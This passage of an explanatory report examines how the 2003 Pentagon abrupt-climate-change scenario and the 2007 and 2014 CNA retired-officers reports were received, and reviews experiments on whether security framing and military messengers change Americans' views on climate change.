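| 2010 | Floating Arctic ice is mostly gone in summer | The ice shrank, but millions of square kilometers remained |
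| 2010 | The Atlantic circulation begins to collapse | It did not collapse |
| 2012 | Cold and drought push Scandinavians south | No such migration took place |
| 2018 | Russia joins the European Union | Russia did not join |
| 2020 | Europe's climate is more like Siberia's | Europe grew warmer |
| 2022 | France and Germany skirmish over access to the Rhine | They remained at peace |
| 2025 | The European Union nears collapse, and China descends into civil war | Neither happened |

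None of these events occurred by its date. A few other entries are too vague to check, such as disagreements with Canada and Mexico over water, and the events for 2027 and 2030 are not yet due. Most of the failures occurred because the ocean circulation did not collapse, and the cold, famines and wars in the scenario depended on that collapse. The Hague, the California levees and the Arctic ice are separate errors, because the scenario placed them in the warming before the collapse and overestimated how quickly that warming would do damage.

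The dates in the scenario gave opponents a simple way to test it, although a scenario is not a forecast and planners can learn from one that never comes true. Scarborough, in *Pentagon wrestles with bogus climate warnings as funds shifted to green agenda*, a Washington Times article of June 2014, listed the scenario's flooded California, ruined Hague and missing ice and added, "None of that has happened." He also wrongly wrote that the consultants had predicted global temperatures would rise by as much as half a degree a year. They gave that rate only for some locations, and half a degree per decade for the world as a whole. Fabius Maximus' *DoD study*, a blog post from the last days of 2019, mocked the report for having climate change "destroy us …in 2020".

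Randall told Scarborough that "of course" the specifics had not come true, and that the report looked at a worst case and was meant to wake people up. This is a fair account of the method, but it also shows the problem with putting dates on a worst case, because readers still remember the details that alarmed them ten years later.

### The newspapers and the Pentagon

The report was unclassified, and the Pentagon agreed to share it with Fortune. Stipp wrote in Fortune that the report "doesn't pretend to be a forecast". He also mentioned *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film due out that summer in which a scientist tries to save the world from an ice age.

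On 22 February 2004, however, the Observer, a London newspaper, ran a story that South Africa's Mail & Guardian reprinted as *Disaster looms* (2004). According to the reprint, US defense chiefs had suppressed a secret report which warned that major European cities "will be sunk beneath rising seas" and that Britain would have a Siberian climate by 2020. The story also cited experts who thought the danger was far greater than terrorism, a comparison that Schwartz and Randall do not make. *Now The Pentagon Tells Bush* (2004), a headline item on the American news program Democracy Now!, repeated the main claims the next day. In *Making Sense of Abrupt Climate Change, or What Would Yoda Do?* (2004), Hsu complained that several newspapers had mistaken a what-if exercise for a literal prophecy of doom.

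The authors, Schwartz and Randall, did little to calm things down. Schwartz told the reporter Borenstein (2004), whose story ran in the Miami Herald, that the scenario could play out in the next five to 15 years. According to the Observer article that Fabius Maximus quotes, Randall said it might already be too late to prevent a disaster.

Pentagon officials denied suppressing anything and gave copies of the report to reporters who asked, according to VOA's *Pentagon Downplays Climate Change Report It Commissioned* (2004). In a short statement quoted in AFP's *Pentagon downplays report on climate change that it commissioned* (2004), Marshall accepted that there was significant scientific evidence on abrupt warming but said that "much of what this study predicts is still speculation". His spokesman told the Associated Press that the report had not fully satisfied Marshall's needs and would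 not go to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The White House spokeswoman for environmental policy said she had neither seen nor read it, according to Get Off This' *Apocalyptic Pentagon report on global warming could spur action on Capitol Hill* (2007), a repost of an environmental news column.

It was an election year, and President George W. Bush opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the international treaty on emissions. His critics now had a Pentagon document to use against him. *Climate Alarmists Misrepresent Pentagon Report*, published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank skeptical of climate policy, accused Greenpeace of pretending that the report demanded emissions cuts. The institute was right about the recommendations. Schwartz and Randall called emission controls "worthwhile", but none of their seven recommendations mentions them. The two asked for better climate models, measures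 of how vulnerable each country was, secure supplies of food and water, and research into controlling the climate.

The recommendations also gave the Pentagon very little to act on, even if its officials believed the report. Marshall had wanted to know, among other things, what climates US forces might encounter around the world. The report does not analyze bases or equipment, and none of its recommendations names a military service or a defense office. Marshall's spokesman did not explain which needs the report had failed to meet, but guidance specific to the military may have been one of them.

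Not everyone in Washington dismissed the report. Brookings' *A grave and gathering threat*, a commentary published in March 2004, treated it as evidence for Rumsfeld's view that the greatest risks may be ones nobody has identified. Ten years later Jeff Kueter, who headed a think tank critical of the climate case and thought the link to US security tenuous, told Scarborough that the report had probably started the modern era of security interest in climate. Breakthrough Institute's *The Guns of Warming*, an essay by a former colleague of the two consultants, similarly argues that the report brought climate change to the Pentagon's attention, though later science had superseded its details. Both men may be right about the report's fame, but its uptake never went beyond being mentioned.

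### Eleven retired officers

CNA, a nonprofit research organization that includes the Navy-funded Center for Naval Analyses, brought together eleven retired generals and admirals in September 2006 as its Military Advisory Board. Sherri Goodman, the Pentagon's environmental security chief in the 1990s, directed the study. Gordon Sullivan, a former Army chief of staff, chaired the board. Other members had commanded US forces in the Pacific and the Middle East, run the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, or headed NASA.

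According to slides from CNA, the organization's staff framed the questions, and the officers heard from scientists, intelligence officials and business leaders. The officers also visited Britain to meet people in government and industry, and gave their views on the regions they knew. CNA's writers then compiled the report under the board's direction and review, according to EPOnline's *Report Calls Global Warming 'Serious National Security Threat'* (2007). The report offered expert judgment based on other people's research and contained no new findings about climate or war. CNA had invited the board's members, so they were not a representative sample of military opinion.

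Several of the retired officers said they had begun as skeptics. Sullivan (2007) said in *Testimony Before the U.S. House of Representatives Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight* that he "came to the Advisory Board as a skeptic", and Joseph Prueher, a former commander in the Pacific, told the Senate much the same. Richard Truly, a former astronaut who had headed NASA, was an exception, having paid serious attention to global warming since his years as director of a government renewable energy laboratory.

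In a talk titled *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*, Gaffney (2007), another board member, listed the rules the officers had set themselves. They would not lay blame, make political statements or pretend to be climate scientists, and they would stay within their "comfort zone". These rules kept them out of the argument about whether humans cause warming. They did not need to settle that argument to say that a naval base might flood.

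The report appeared in April 2007. In it, the officers concluded that climate change seriously threatened US national security, would worsen instability in volatile regions and would add to tensions even in stable ones. They also argued that climate change, security and dependence on foreign energy were linked, so that solutions to one would affect the others. They made five recommendations:

- The government should build the security consequences of climate change into its national security and defense strategies.
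- The United States should take a stronger role in stabilizing the climate.
- It should help less developed countries prepare for the effects.
- The Defense Department should improve its combat power by using energy more efficiently.
- The department should assess how rising seas, extreme weather and other effects would change its bases over the next 30 to 40 years.

The officers asked for more on emissions than Schwartz and Randall had. Sullivan explained that stabilizing the climate would involve targets for long-term reductions in greenhouse gases. Unlike Schwartz and Randall, the officers also proposed two tasks for the Pentagon itself, a study of its bases and a program to save fuel, which it could begin whatever Congress decided about emissions.

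The officers' time horizon also suited defense planners. According to CNA, the officers looked 30 to 40 years ahead because new military capabilities take that long to develop. They attached no year to any flood or war, so critics had no dated predictions to check a decade later. But a warning that climate change "will add to tensions" is compatible with almost any future, so it is difficult to say what would have proved the officers wrong.

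### What "threat multiplier" meant

In the second finding of CNA's summary, the officers call climate change a "threat multiplier" for volatile regions. This is the report's best-known phrase, and Goodman generally gets the credit for it. It adapts "force multiplier", a military term for anything that lets a unit achieve more than its numbers would suggest. The phrase implies that climate change worsens existing threats, and so does the most harm where a government is already weak.

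Charles Wald, a retired Air Force general and former deputy commander of US forces in Europe and most of Africa, explained the idea to the Senate with the example of Darfur, in western Sudan. Long droughts turned grazing land into desert, and nomads who moved south for water and pasture came into conflict with farmers. Population growth and ethnic differences made the competition worse, and it became violent. Wald said the conflict had many root causes but called it "a perfect case study" of the effect, a description researchers have since disputed.

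His other example was closer to an officer's daily work. If the sea flooded the Niger Delta, or storms damaged the oil wells there, the region would lose its main income and millions of Nigerians might have to move. Wald's old headquarters had already considered how it would respond to a major civil disruption in Nigeria, where about 36,000 Americans lived. Truly added that climate change could cause such emergencies in several places at once, whereas commanders were used to conflicts confined to one region. A rising sea that floods the Niger Delta also floods the deltas of the Ganges, the Nile and the Mississippi.

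In 2007 officials worried most about terrorism and failed states, and the officers presented climate change as something that would produce more of both. That made the phrase "threat multiplier" easy to accept, but officials could accept it without committing to much. The Breakthrough Institute's essay on the Pentagon's 2021 Climate Risk Analysis argues that every activity the analysis proposed to fund, from medical evacuation to supply lines, had been a priority long before anyone thought about climate change. The essay concludes that climate security became a reason for "demanding more, rather than for acting differently". That is perhaps too severe, since moving a base's generators uphill is acting differently. But a planner cannot use the phrase to decide how much to spend, because it does not specify how large the multiplier is.

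### Acting without certainty

The officers argued against waiting for better science. Sullivan said that commanders never have complete certainty, and that if they wait for it "something bad is going to happen on the battlefield", a line that Gaffney put on one of his slides. Sullivan told the House subcommittee that the Cold War had also threatened catastrophe, and that the country had averted it by investing in military preparedness.

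This is a good reply to the claim that nobody should act until scientists agree on everything. But it does not show that a particular harm is likely, and people could use it to argue for preparing for almost any danger. A commander who sends troops to guard against one uncertain threat has fewer left for the others. Joseph Biden, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, raised a version of this objection when he asked what Prueher would tell someone who thought the country was already stretched thin. Prueher answered that serving commanders were busy with urgent problems, while climate change was important and becoming urgent. He said the country should use the time it still had to think about climate change in advance.

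Schwartz and Randall had similarly argued in 2003 that even a small chance of abrupt climate change deserved attention because the consequences could be dire. The officers may have been more persuasive because they had spent their careers making decisions about such risks. They also asked for smaller first steps, such as studies, which take less certainty to justify.

### From the hearing room to the law

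The exchange took place on 9 May 2007, at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing printed as *Climate Change* (2007). Biden recalled that he had started quoting the 2003 report in speeches in 2004 and that people would "literally glaze over" at the idea that global warming could cause wars. Carrying the report with him did not help much. He said the officers' report now took "all excuses" off the table. Later in the hearing he remembered the 2003 report as discussing a point of no return around 2040, but it contains no such date.

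Barbara Boxer, who chaired the environment committee, admitted that in 2003 she "didn't pay enough attention". She said her interest came from further reading and from Al Gore's 2006 film, *An Inconvenient Truth*. Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, took the officers seriously but expected many Americans to dismiss the hearing as an indulgence in broad thinking about uncertain events several decades away.

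Biden also asked whether officers still in uniform felt the same urgency. Wald doubted that many had thought about the subject as much as the board had. Truly said most were not paying attention to it, and he hoped his own grandson, who was in the Army's Special Forces and between deployments to Colombia and Afghanistan, was not thinking about climate change. The board therefore had the authority of the armed forces behind a view that most serving officers had not yet reached.

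Congress was already moving in the same direction. Before the hearing, senators from both parties had introduced a bill calling for a National Intelligence Estimate on climate change, and the officers endorsed it. ABC News' *Climate Change and National Security* (2007) reported that two days after the hearing, the House passed an intelligence bill that required spy agencies to study the effects of warming. The officers' first recommendation closely resembles section 951, the law that took effect the following January. The Pentagon did not deliver its study of bases until January 2019, almost twelve years after the officers' report. It covered 79 installations and looked only 20 years ahead.

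The officers also had help from abroad. Britain used its turn chairing the UN Security Council to hold the council's first debate on climate change in April 2007. Wilson Center's *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007), an account of an event with three of the officers, quotes a British diplomat on the appeal of treating climate change as a security issue: "Security is seen as an imperative, not an option."

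### The stronger wording of 2014

Supporters of climate legislation also saw the appeal of the security argument. According to Leber's *Security issues seen as selling points for climate legislation*, John Warner, a retired Republican senator and former secretary of the Navy, urged his old colleagues in 2009 to include national security in their climate bill so that it would pass. After that, opponents had good reason to see the security argument as part of a campaign for emissions cuts.

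CNA's board, which now had 16 members, published an update, *National Security and the Accelerating Risks of Climate Change*, on 13 May 2014. In the summary reproduced in NewEnergyNews' *Memorial Day Study* (2014), the members said that nearly seven years of scientific developments had compelled them to return to the subject. Their language was stronger than in 2007, when they had mostly described what climate change would do to unstable countries in coming decades. According to the summary by Climate Diplomacy, they now argued that its effects were already serving as "catalysts for conflict" in vulnerable regions. Because this claim was about the present, readers could check it against actual wars.

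The Obama administration welcomed the report, but nine days after its publication the House of Representatives approved an amendment that would have barred the Pentagon from spending money to assess climate change and its implications for national security. The vote split almost entirely along party lines, with only four Democrats in favor and three Republicans against, according to a news story reposted in *Ignoring climate change* (Westenra, 2014). The Pentagon still published its second adaptation roadmap later that year.

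Critics also attacked the officers themselves. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the Energy Foundation, a funder of climate campaigns, had paid for the study. Paul Kern, the board's new chairman, was a director of a company that sold climate-monitoring equipment, and four members also advised the Center for Climate & Security, which campaigns on the issue. A CNA spokeswoman replied that the members' careers had rested on honest and objective assessments. The newspaper did not show that these ties had altered any finding, but the ties weakened the impression that disinterested officers had changed their minds.

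A reader who wrote about the update in Small Wars Journal, an online magazine about military affairs, reacted more mildly. The title puzzled him and the subject was outside his expertise, but he thought it was always a good idea for the Army to prepare for extreme climates, "whether that supposes cold, hot, wet, dry or whatever".

### Other ways to describe the future

Planners and think tanks tried several other kinds of scenario after 2003. In November 2007 two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, published *The Age of Consequences*, which set out three futures of increasing severity. US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Assessment in 2008, and that December the National Defense University ran a war game about a flood in Bangladesh. In 2016 a Pentagon-led group of scientists published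 sea-level scenarios for more than 1,700 military sites around the world, and in 2019 the Army War College released *Implications of Climate Change for the U.S. Army*.

| Work | Time horizon | Severity | How it expressed likelihood | Decision it could serve | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 scenario | To 2030 | Extreme | Plausible, "not the most likely" | None specific to the Pentagon | Officials distanced themselves |
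| CNA, 2007 | 30 to 40 years | Serious, without figures | Projected effects, no probabilities | Strategies and a study of bases | Senate hearing, then a similar law |
| CNA, 2014 | Present and coming decades | Serious and accelerating | Some effects already under way | Adaptation plans | White House praise, hostile House vote |
| *The Age of Consequences*, 2007 | 2040 and 2100 | Warming of 1.3°C, 2.6°C or 5.6°C | "Expected", "severe", "catastrophic" | Broad foreign policy | Wide citation, no official disavowal |
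| Intelligence assessment, 2008 | 2030 | Mid-range | Judgments with stated confidence | Intelligence and foreign policy priorities | Complaints from both parties |
| War game, 2008 | A single crisis | One large disaster | None, since players take the event as given | Who responds, and with what | Little public controversy |
| Sea-level scenarios, 2016 | 2035, 2065 and 2100 | 0.2 to 2 meters by 2100 | Five scenarios, none singled out as the forecast | Where and how high to build | Mostly technical readers |
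| Army War College, 2019 | About 50 years | Severe | Treats the main effects as likely | Army equipment and training | Headlines about military collapse |

*The Age of Consequences* described three futures of increasing severity, so a reader could reject the worst and still accept the others. The mildest followed a standard projection by the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, and the authors treated it as the least that governments should prepare for. The middle case was still lurid, with wars over rivers likely and nuclear war possible. But no government department had commissioned the report, so no official had to say whether he believed it.

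Intelligence analysts used the IPCC's mid-range projections for the 2008 assessment, much as Congress had just required military planners to do. Thomas Fingar, who presented the unclassified findings to two House committees that June, said that climate change alone was unlikely to cause any state to fail before 2030 but would worsen existing problems such as poverty and weak government. Some Republicans thought the work was a poor use of intelligence staff, and some Democrats objected that the full text was secret. Mid-range projections are easy to defend, but they leave out the unlikely disasters that Marshall's office was meant to consider. Kern told the Wilson Center audience that military planners normally consider the full range from worst case to best.

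Intelligence analysts can also grade each claim separately. *Implications for US National Security of Anticipated Climate Change*, a 2016 National Intelligence Council paper, calls extreme weather and rising seas "almost certain" to have significant social, economic, political and security implications within 20 years, but only "likely" to pose significant national security challenges for the United States. Readers can see where the authors are less confident. That is hard to see in the 2003 scenario, which describes both the melting of the ice and the accession of Russia in the present tense without qualification.

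War games routinely deal with worst cases, and The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's 'All Hell Breaking Loose' Scenario for Climate Change* describes how often the Pentagon trains with them. In the 2008 game, the flood drove hundreds of thousands of people from Bangladesh into India, and the players had to deal with religious conflict and disease. They knew the flood was invented, and they did not need to believe it was probable to learn who would have to supply the ships. The 2003 scenario might have caused no trouble if it had been presented as the opening of such a game.

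Sea-level scenarios are the least dramatic of these works and the easiest to use. An engineer designing a submarine dock can plan for one of the higher figures, because a flood there would be disastrous, and accept a lower one for a parking lot. But politics affected even routine work on bases. NRDC, an environmental group that opposed the administration, reported in *Defense Department falls in line with climate denialism* that officials under President Donald Trump cut mentions of "climate change" from 23 to one in a draft survey of bases.

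The Army War College report met much the same fate as the 2003 scenario. It covered a period of roughly 50 years and discussed practical problems such as the difficulty of supplying troops with drinking water in dry country and the weakness of the civilian power grid. In October 2019 the news site Vice ran the story under a headline saying that the US military could collapse within 20 years.

### What might explain the difference

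The works that served a specific decision gave officials the least trouble. This is weak evidence in their favor, because most had small technical audiences and no newspaper tried to make a story of them. The 2003 scenario and the 2007 report did face the public, but they differed in almost every way that could matter. The 2007 report had a milder scenario, better-known messengers, clearer requests and a planned release, and it appeared in a year when climate change was already in the news.

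Frightening content alone seems unlikely to explain why officials disowned the 2003 scenario, because *The Age of Consequences* was also frightening and they did not disown it. Who was responsible for the report probably mattered more. In 2004, with the president running for re-election, reporters could ask the Pentagon whether it stood behind a study it had paid for. The retired officers spoke for themselves in 2007, and no serving official had to agree with them.

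The officers' rank cannot be the whole explanation either. In 2014 a board with several of the same members, and more scientific evidence, met almost solid Republican opposition in the House. The comparison is imperfect because the wording had changed by then, and the amendment's supporters may have been responding more to Obama's policies than to the report. Still, the opposition suggests that generals could not protect the subject once the parties had divided over it. Experiments can vary the messenger while keeping the message the same, but researchers have mostly run them on the public, not on defense officials.

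Timing is the explanation best supported by direct testimony. A report by eleven retired officers would have had a harder time winning support in 2004. When Boxer explained what had changed her mind, she did not cite a general. Democrats had taken control of Congress in January 2007, and the bill for an intelligence estimate predated the hearing. Even Bush had called climate change a "serious challenge" in that year's State of the Union address, which CNA quoted in its summary.

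The two reports shared some of their audience, so their receptions were not independent. Biden had been quoting the 2003 scenario for three years before he welcomed the retired officers, and Boxer reminded the committee of it in her opening remarks. Although Marshall disowned the scenario, it may have helped prepare the audience for the 2007 report.

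## What do experiments show about security frames and military messengers?

Survey experiments show fairly consistently that Americans who read that climate change threatens national security become somewhat more likely to agree. Results conflict on whether the message also makes them more worried about climate change in general or more willing to accept that humans cause it. The message has hardly changed support for laws to cut emissions. Having a general or a soldier deliver it helped in some experiments and hurt in at least one.

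In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different text and then ask everyone the same questions. The groups are alike on average, so a difference in their answers probably comes from the texts. Researchers can vary the frame, which is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes, or the messenger, which is the person or body named as its source. The retired officers' 2007 report combined a security frame with military messengers, so nobody can tell from its reception which of the two mattered.

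### Changing the frame

In December 2010, Myers and colleagues had 1,127 US residents read a news article that stressed the risks of climate change to the environment, public health or national security. Readers then clicked on the sentences that made them hopeful or angry. The health article raised the most hope and the least anger, while the security article raised the least hope and the most anger. The security article particularly angered people who already doubted or dismissed climate change. One of the two sentences that angered them most was about the Pentagon's latest Quadrennial Defense Review, which had called global warming a key issue for national security.

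These readers may have felt that someone was using a cause they cared about to sell them one they rejected. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, mention another explanation that Myers and colleagues considered: the message and the messenger did not match, and readers may have been angry at the experimenters for making claims about national security. Either way, a click indicating anger does not show that anyone's opinion changed.

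McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, measured the opinions of 1,591 Americans recruited in early 2014 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read that scientists, policymakers and others were urging cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Most then read about 300 words arguing that cuts would be good for the economy, national security, public health or the stewardship of God's creation. Some also read a 142-word passage with the usual arguments against climate science.

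People who read the security argument rated policies to cut emissions as more helpful to national security than people who had read only the basic text did, by a full point on a seven-point scale. The gain fell to 0.66 points when the denial passage followed. Members of military families reacted much like everyone else. But the security argument did not change people's broader views, such as whether climate change is real or whether the country should cut its emissions.

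The denial passage did change those views, although it was less than half as long. According to the published coefficients, it lowered support for emissions cuts by about 0.6 points among extremely conservative readers and made almost no difference among extremely liberal ones. McCright and colleagues concluded that earlier experiments had probably overestimated the effect of frames, because people outside a survey also hear opposing messages.

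Two experiments found signs that frames could backfire among Republicans. In *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, Singh and Swanson (2017) gave Mechanical Turk workers a paragraph-long news story that presented climate change as a matter of national security, human rights or the environment. The stories had no overall effect on how important people thought climate policy was, but they could lead Republicans and others on the right to consider it less important.

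Zhou (2016) got a stronger result. In March 2014 he surveyed 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents. Most read a paragraph that linked climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disasters and ended with a call for public action. Each paragraph was attributed to a fictional politician, either a Republican former congressman or a Democrat. According to *Polarization may cause climate communication to backfire* (2016), a Duke press release, Zhou wrote the market and security paragraphs to appeal to Republicans and expected them to work best when attributed to a Republican.

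All eight versions backfired. People who read one of the paragraphs were more opposed to government action, less willing to act themselves and surer of their opinions than a control group that had read a single sentence asking them to consider climate change as a political issue. The effects were two to three times as large among the third of the sample most interested in politics. Zhou attributes the backfire to motivated reasoning, in which people defend beliefs that are part of their identity by looking for faults in whatever contradicts them. He expected Democrats to react the same way to messages calling climate change a hoax.

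*Speaking Through Security or Health* (2021), a summary of an Indiana University thesis, describes a similar pattern among 1,155 Americans. Republicans who read about climate change as a security or health problem supported climate policies less than Republicans in the control group, and the health message reduced support more. Among Democrats and independents, the security message did better than the health message. Myers and colleagues had found the opposite a decade earlier, when health was the safest frame. The thesis suggests, only as a guess, that the results changed because the COVID-19 pandemic had divided the parties over health officials. If that is right, a frame that tests well one year may do badly a few years later.

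"National security" also covers several different arguments. Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, separated three of them: instability abroad, local threats, and dependence on foreign energy. The energy argument had the strongest effect, making Republicans more favorable to climate action and Democrats less favorable. An experiment that combined all three arguments, as the retired officers' 2007 report did, or averaged results across the parties, could easily find no effect.

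### Changing the messenger

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland tested the suggestion that the security message needed a better speaker. In July 2018 they gave 1,850 Mechanical Turk workers an appeal for energy efficiency and renewable energy that described either the environmental or the security effects of climate change. They attributed the appeal to military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or unnamed "groups", which made ten versions.

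Military leaders made people more likely to consider climate change a threat to national security, whichever appeal they delivered. Among Republicans who read the security appeal, military leaders raised the average answer from 2.09 to 2.56 on a five-point scale, still below the midpoint. These Republicans' support for laws promoting renewable energy rose by 0.13 on a seven-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. When climate scientists delivered the security appeal, people in the full sample were less convinced that climate change was happening than when it was not attributed to anyone in particular.

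The Center for Climate & Security wrote that military leaders had, on average, the strongest effect on beliefs, but Bolsen and colleagues credited Republican leaders with an equal effect. The only noticeable gain in Republicans' support for renewable energy laws, about half a point, came when Republican leaders delivered the environmental appeal.

These results are less solid than they look. Only 287 Republicans read the security appeal, fewer than 60 for each speaker. The tables also use a lenient standard, marking a result in either direction as significant if it passes a one-tailed test at 10 percent, so chance alone would produce a marked result about one time in five. The table for Republicans has 56 comparisons, of which about 11 would be marked by chance, and 14 are marked. The 0.47-point gain is one of the stronger results, at about twice its standard error, but it needs to be replicated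 before anyone relies on it.

Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021), in *A call to arms for climate change*, used an ordinary soldier as the messenger instead of a general because they thought readers might suspect senior officers of political ambitions. In May 2019, they had 1,702 US adults read a short opinion piece by either a soldier with ten years in the Army or a climate scientist. The piece was about either the environment or national security. A control group read about the history of baseball.

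Motta and colleagues' main finding was that 38 percent of the most conservative readers of the soldier's piece on national security believed that humans cause climate change, compared with 16 percent of the most conservative readers in the control group. They presented this as evidence for combining a military speaker with a security frame. The middle rows of this table show figures for the other three articles, calculated from the published coefficients.

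| Article | Very conservative readers who believe humans cause climate change | Very conservative readers who consider warming very or extremely dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| History of baseball | 16% | 19% |
| Scientist on the environment | 32% | 23% |
| Soldier on the environment | 31% | 19% |
| Scientist on national security | 37% | 27% |
| Soldier on national security | 38% | 31% |

The scientist's article about national security increased belief that humans cause climate change almost as much as the soldier's article did. Most of the increase seems to come from reading any article on climate change instead of one about baseball. The soldier's advantage was slightly larger for concern about climate change, but the margins of error are much wider than the differences between the articles. None of the four articles changed conservatives' support for climate policy.

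In *Do Source cues or frames matter*, Payne, Gainous and Merry (2021) attributed messages to either the US military or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and had them warn of threats to national security or to the economy. They chose the military because it is the most trusted public institution in the country. Yet the military source generally left both Democrats and Republicans less convinced that humans cause climate change, while the EPA had a more positive influence. The EPA works on pollution and climate policy, but readers may have wondered why the armed forces were telling them about the causes of warming. The retired officers of 2007 had deliberately avoided discussing those causes.

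Reviewers have found few other experiments on this question. *Counteracting climate denial*, a 2024 systematic review, counted three studies that supported using trusted speakers of any kind, including conservative politicians and an evangelical climate scientist. Military and conservative speakers increased conservative students' support for policies to limit climate change. Among conservatives more generally, military speakers increased concern about climate change but not support for such policies.

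### A general in an advertisement

In a paper published in 2021, Goldberg and colleagues tested a month of video advertisements shown in people's social media feeds rather than in a survey. The ads ran in two politically mixed congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. In one video, according to Good Morning America, a retired Air Force general explained that climate change threatens national security and makes the military's work harder. The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* identifies the general as Ron Keys and reports that he emphasized the number of bases at risk from rising seas.

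The researchers surveyed 1,600 people in the districts before and after the campaign. Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points, according to *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021), a news summary of the paper. Compared with a survey experiment, this is better evidence that the effect can persist in ordinary life, where people scroll past advertisements and hear opposing views.

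The campaign provides little evidence about generals, however, because it tested the videos as a set, and another of them featured Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist. It also had an easy audience. Grist reported that the advertising software picked out conservatives in the middle of the range of opinion on climate change and showed them the videos as often as possible. Goldberg and colleagues also warned, in a passage quoted by The Journalist's Resource, that changing people's beliefs about climate change does not always change their behavior or the policies they support.

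| Experiment | Sample | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and colleagues | 1,127 US residents, 2010 | Environment, health or security frame | Security frame angered doubters most |
| McCright and colleagues | 1,591 US adults, 2014 | Four frames, with or without a denial message | Security frame: +1.00 (of 7) on whether emissions policy helps security, +0.66 with denial; no change in general views |
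| Zhou | 478 Republicans and leaners, 2014 | Four frames, Republican or Democratic speaker | All eight versions backfired |
| Singh and Swanson | US adults, 2015 | Security, human rights or environment frame | No overall effect; some loss among Republicans |
| Bolsen and colleagues | 1,850 US adults, 2018 | Two frames, four speakers or none | Military speaker with security frame: +0.47 (of 5) on security threat among Republicans; no clear change on laws |
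| Motta and colleagues | 1,702 US adults, 2019 | Soldier or scientist, security or environment frame | Soldier on security: belief in human cause 38% against 16% among the most conservative; no change on policy |
| Payne and colleagues | US public | Military or EPA, security or economic frame | Military source weakened belief in human cause in both parties |
| *Speaking Through Security or Health* | 1,155 US adults | Security or health frame | Both lowered policy support among Republicans |
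| Gainous and Merry | US public | Three kinds of security frame | Energy dependence: positive for Republicans, negative for Democrats |
| Goldberg and colleagues | 1,600 people in two districts | A month of video advertisements | Republicans' understanding up several percentage points |

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement among the experiments comes from their asking different questions. The effects are largest when the question repeats what the message has just argued, for example that cutting emissions helps national security. They are smaller or less consistent for beliefs about climate change as a whole, and close to zero for support for policy. A voter can reasonably believe that rising seas endanger the naval base at Norfolk and still oppose limits on power plants, because limits cost money and the Navy could build higher piers.

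The experiments also compare the military speaker with different things. Bolsen and colleagues compared a general's message with the same message without a named source, so their result shows what the general added. Motta and colleagues compared a whole article with one about baseball, so their result combines the effects of the soldier and the rest of the article. This helps explain why the soldier seems to have raised belief in a human cause while the military source in Payne's experiment lowered it. If the rest of the article caused most of the increase and the soldier very little, the two results are not far apart. Bolsen and colleagues suggest that a speaker helps most on subjects where the audience considers him an expert, and few people would consider a soldier an expert on what causes warming.

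A messenger's party probably matters more than their rank. In Bolsen's experiment, Republicans became more inclined to call climate change a hoax when Democratic leaders delivered the environmental appeal. When Republican leaders delivered the security appeal, Republicans became less inclined to think that politics drives climate research, by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. A 2025 experiment, *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, compared researchers with podcasters as sources of information about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Republicans trusted a source 34 percent more when the source shared their party, and Democrats 28 percent more, but whether the source was a researcher or a podcaster made little difference.

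Zhou's Republican speaker did not help at all, which seems to contradict this. But he was a single, unknown former congressman, and readers may have taken him for a defector. The phrase Bolsen and colleagues used, "Republican leaders in the House and Senate", suggests that the party itself has changed its position. Similarly, a general may persuade conservatives only as long as they consider generals to be on their side, or at least on nobody else's. The newspaper attacks on the retired officers' funding in 2014 were meant to undermine that impression.

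Some of the conflict between results may be due to chance. Researchers who divide a sample by party and message are often comparing groups of only 50 or 60 people. In groups that small, a real effect of a few percentage points can go undetected or appear reversed.

### Do messages really backfire?

Zhou's experiment shows how this could happen. He compared eight messages with the same control group, and each of the nine groups had about 53 people. If the control group happened to be a little friendlier to climate action than other Republicans, every message would seem to backfire. The eight results are therefore much weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. The larger effects among people interested in politics come from even fewer readers, about 18 in each group.

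Larger and more recent experiments give less reason to fear a backlash. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,000 American climate skeptics and gave two-thirds of them a real news article about climate change. The articles raised concern about climate change by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect. Other people had been asked beforehand to predict the result. Climate advocates expected no change, and skeptics expected the articles to backfire. The researchers had picked the 60 articles that people thought would be most persuasive, so they were not typical news.

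Even these articles did not raise support for climate policy in the group as a whole, or persuade people to give more of their bonus to a climate charity. Policy support did increase among the weaker skeptics. The strongest skeptics reacted with mildly negative emotions, which fits what Myers and colleagues saw in 2010. Some readers may well resent such messages without becoming more opposed to what they advocate.

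The largest test so far is *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tried to repeat the results of three much-cited strategies and found limited evidence that they worked. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. They had agreed the design of this test with the journal in advance, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results. Six messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. None increased donations to environmental groups.

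Voelkel and colleagues also found that the messages worked about equally well on both parties. This is evidence against the theories that Republicans will recoil from climate messages and that a message written specially for them will win them over. The most effective message for convincing people that temperatures had risen was that scientists agree humans are changing the climate, according to *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026). Voelkel told Reinhart and Pobis that a short message is more like a session of physical therapy than like surgery, because it does not fix the problem permanently.

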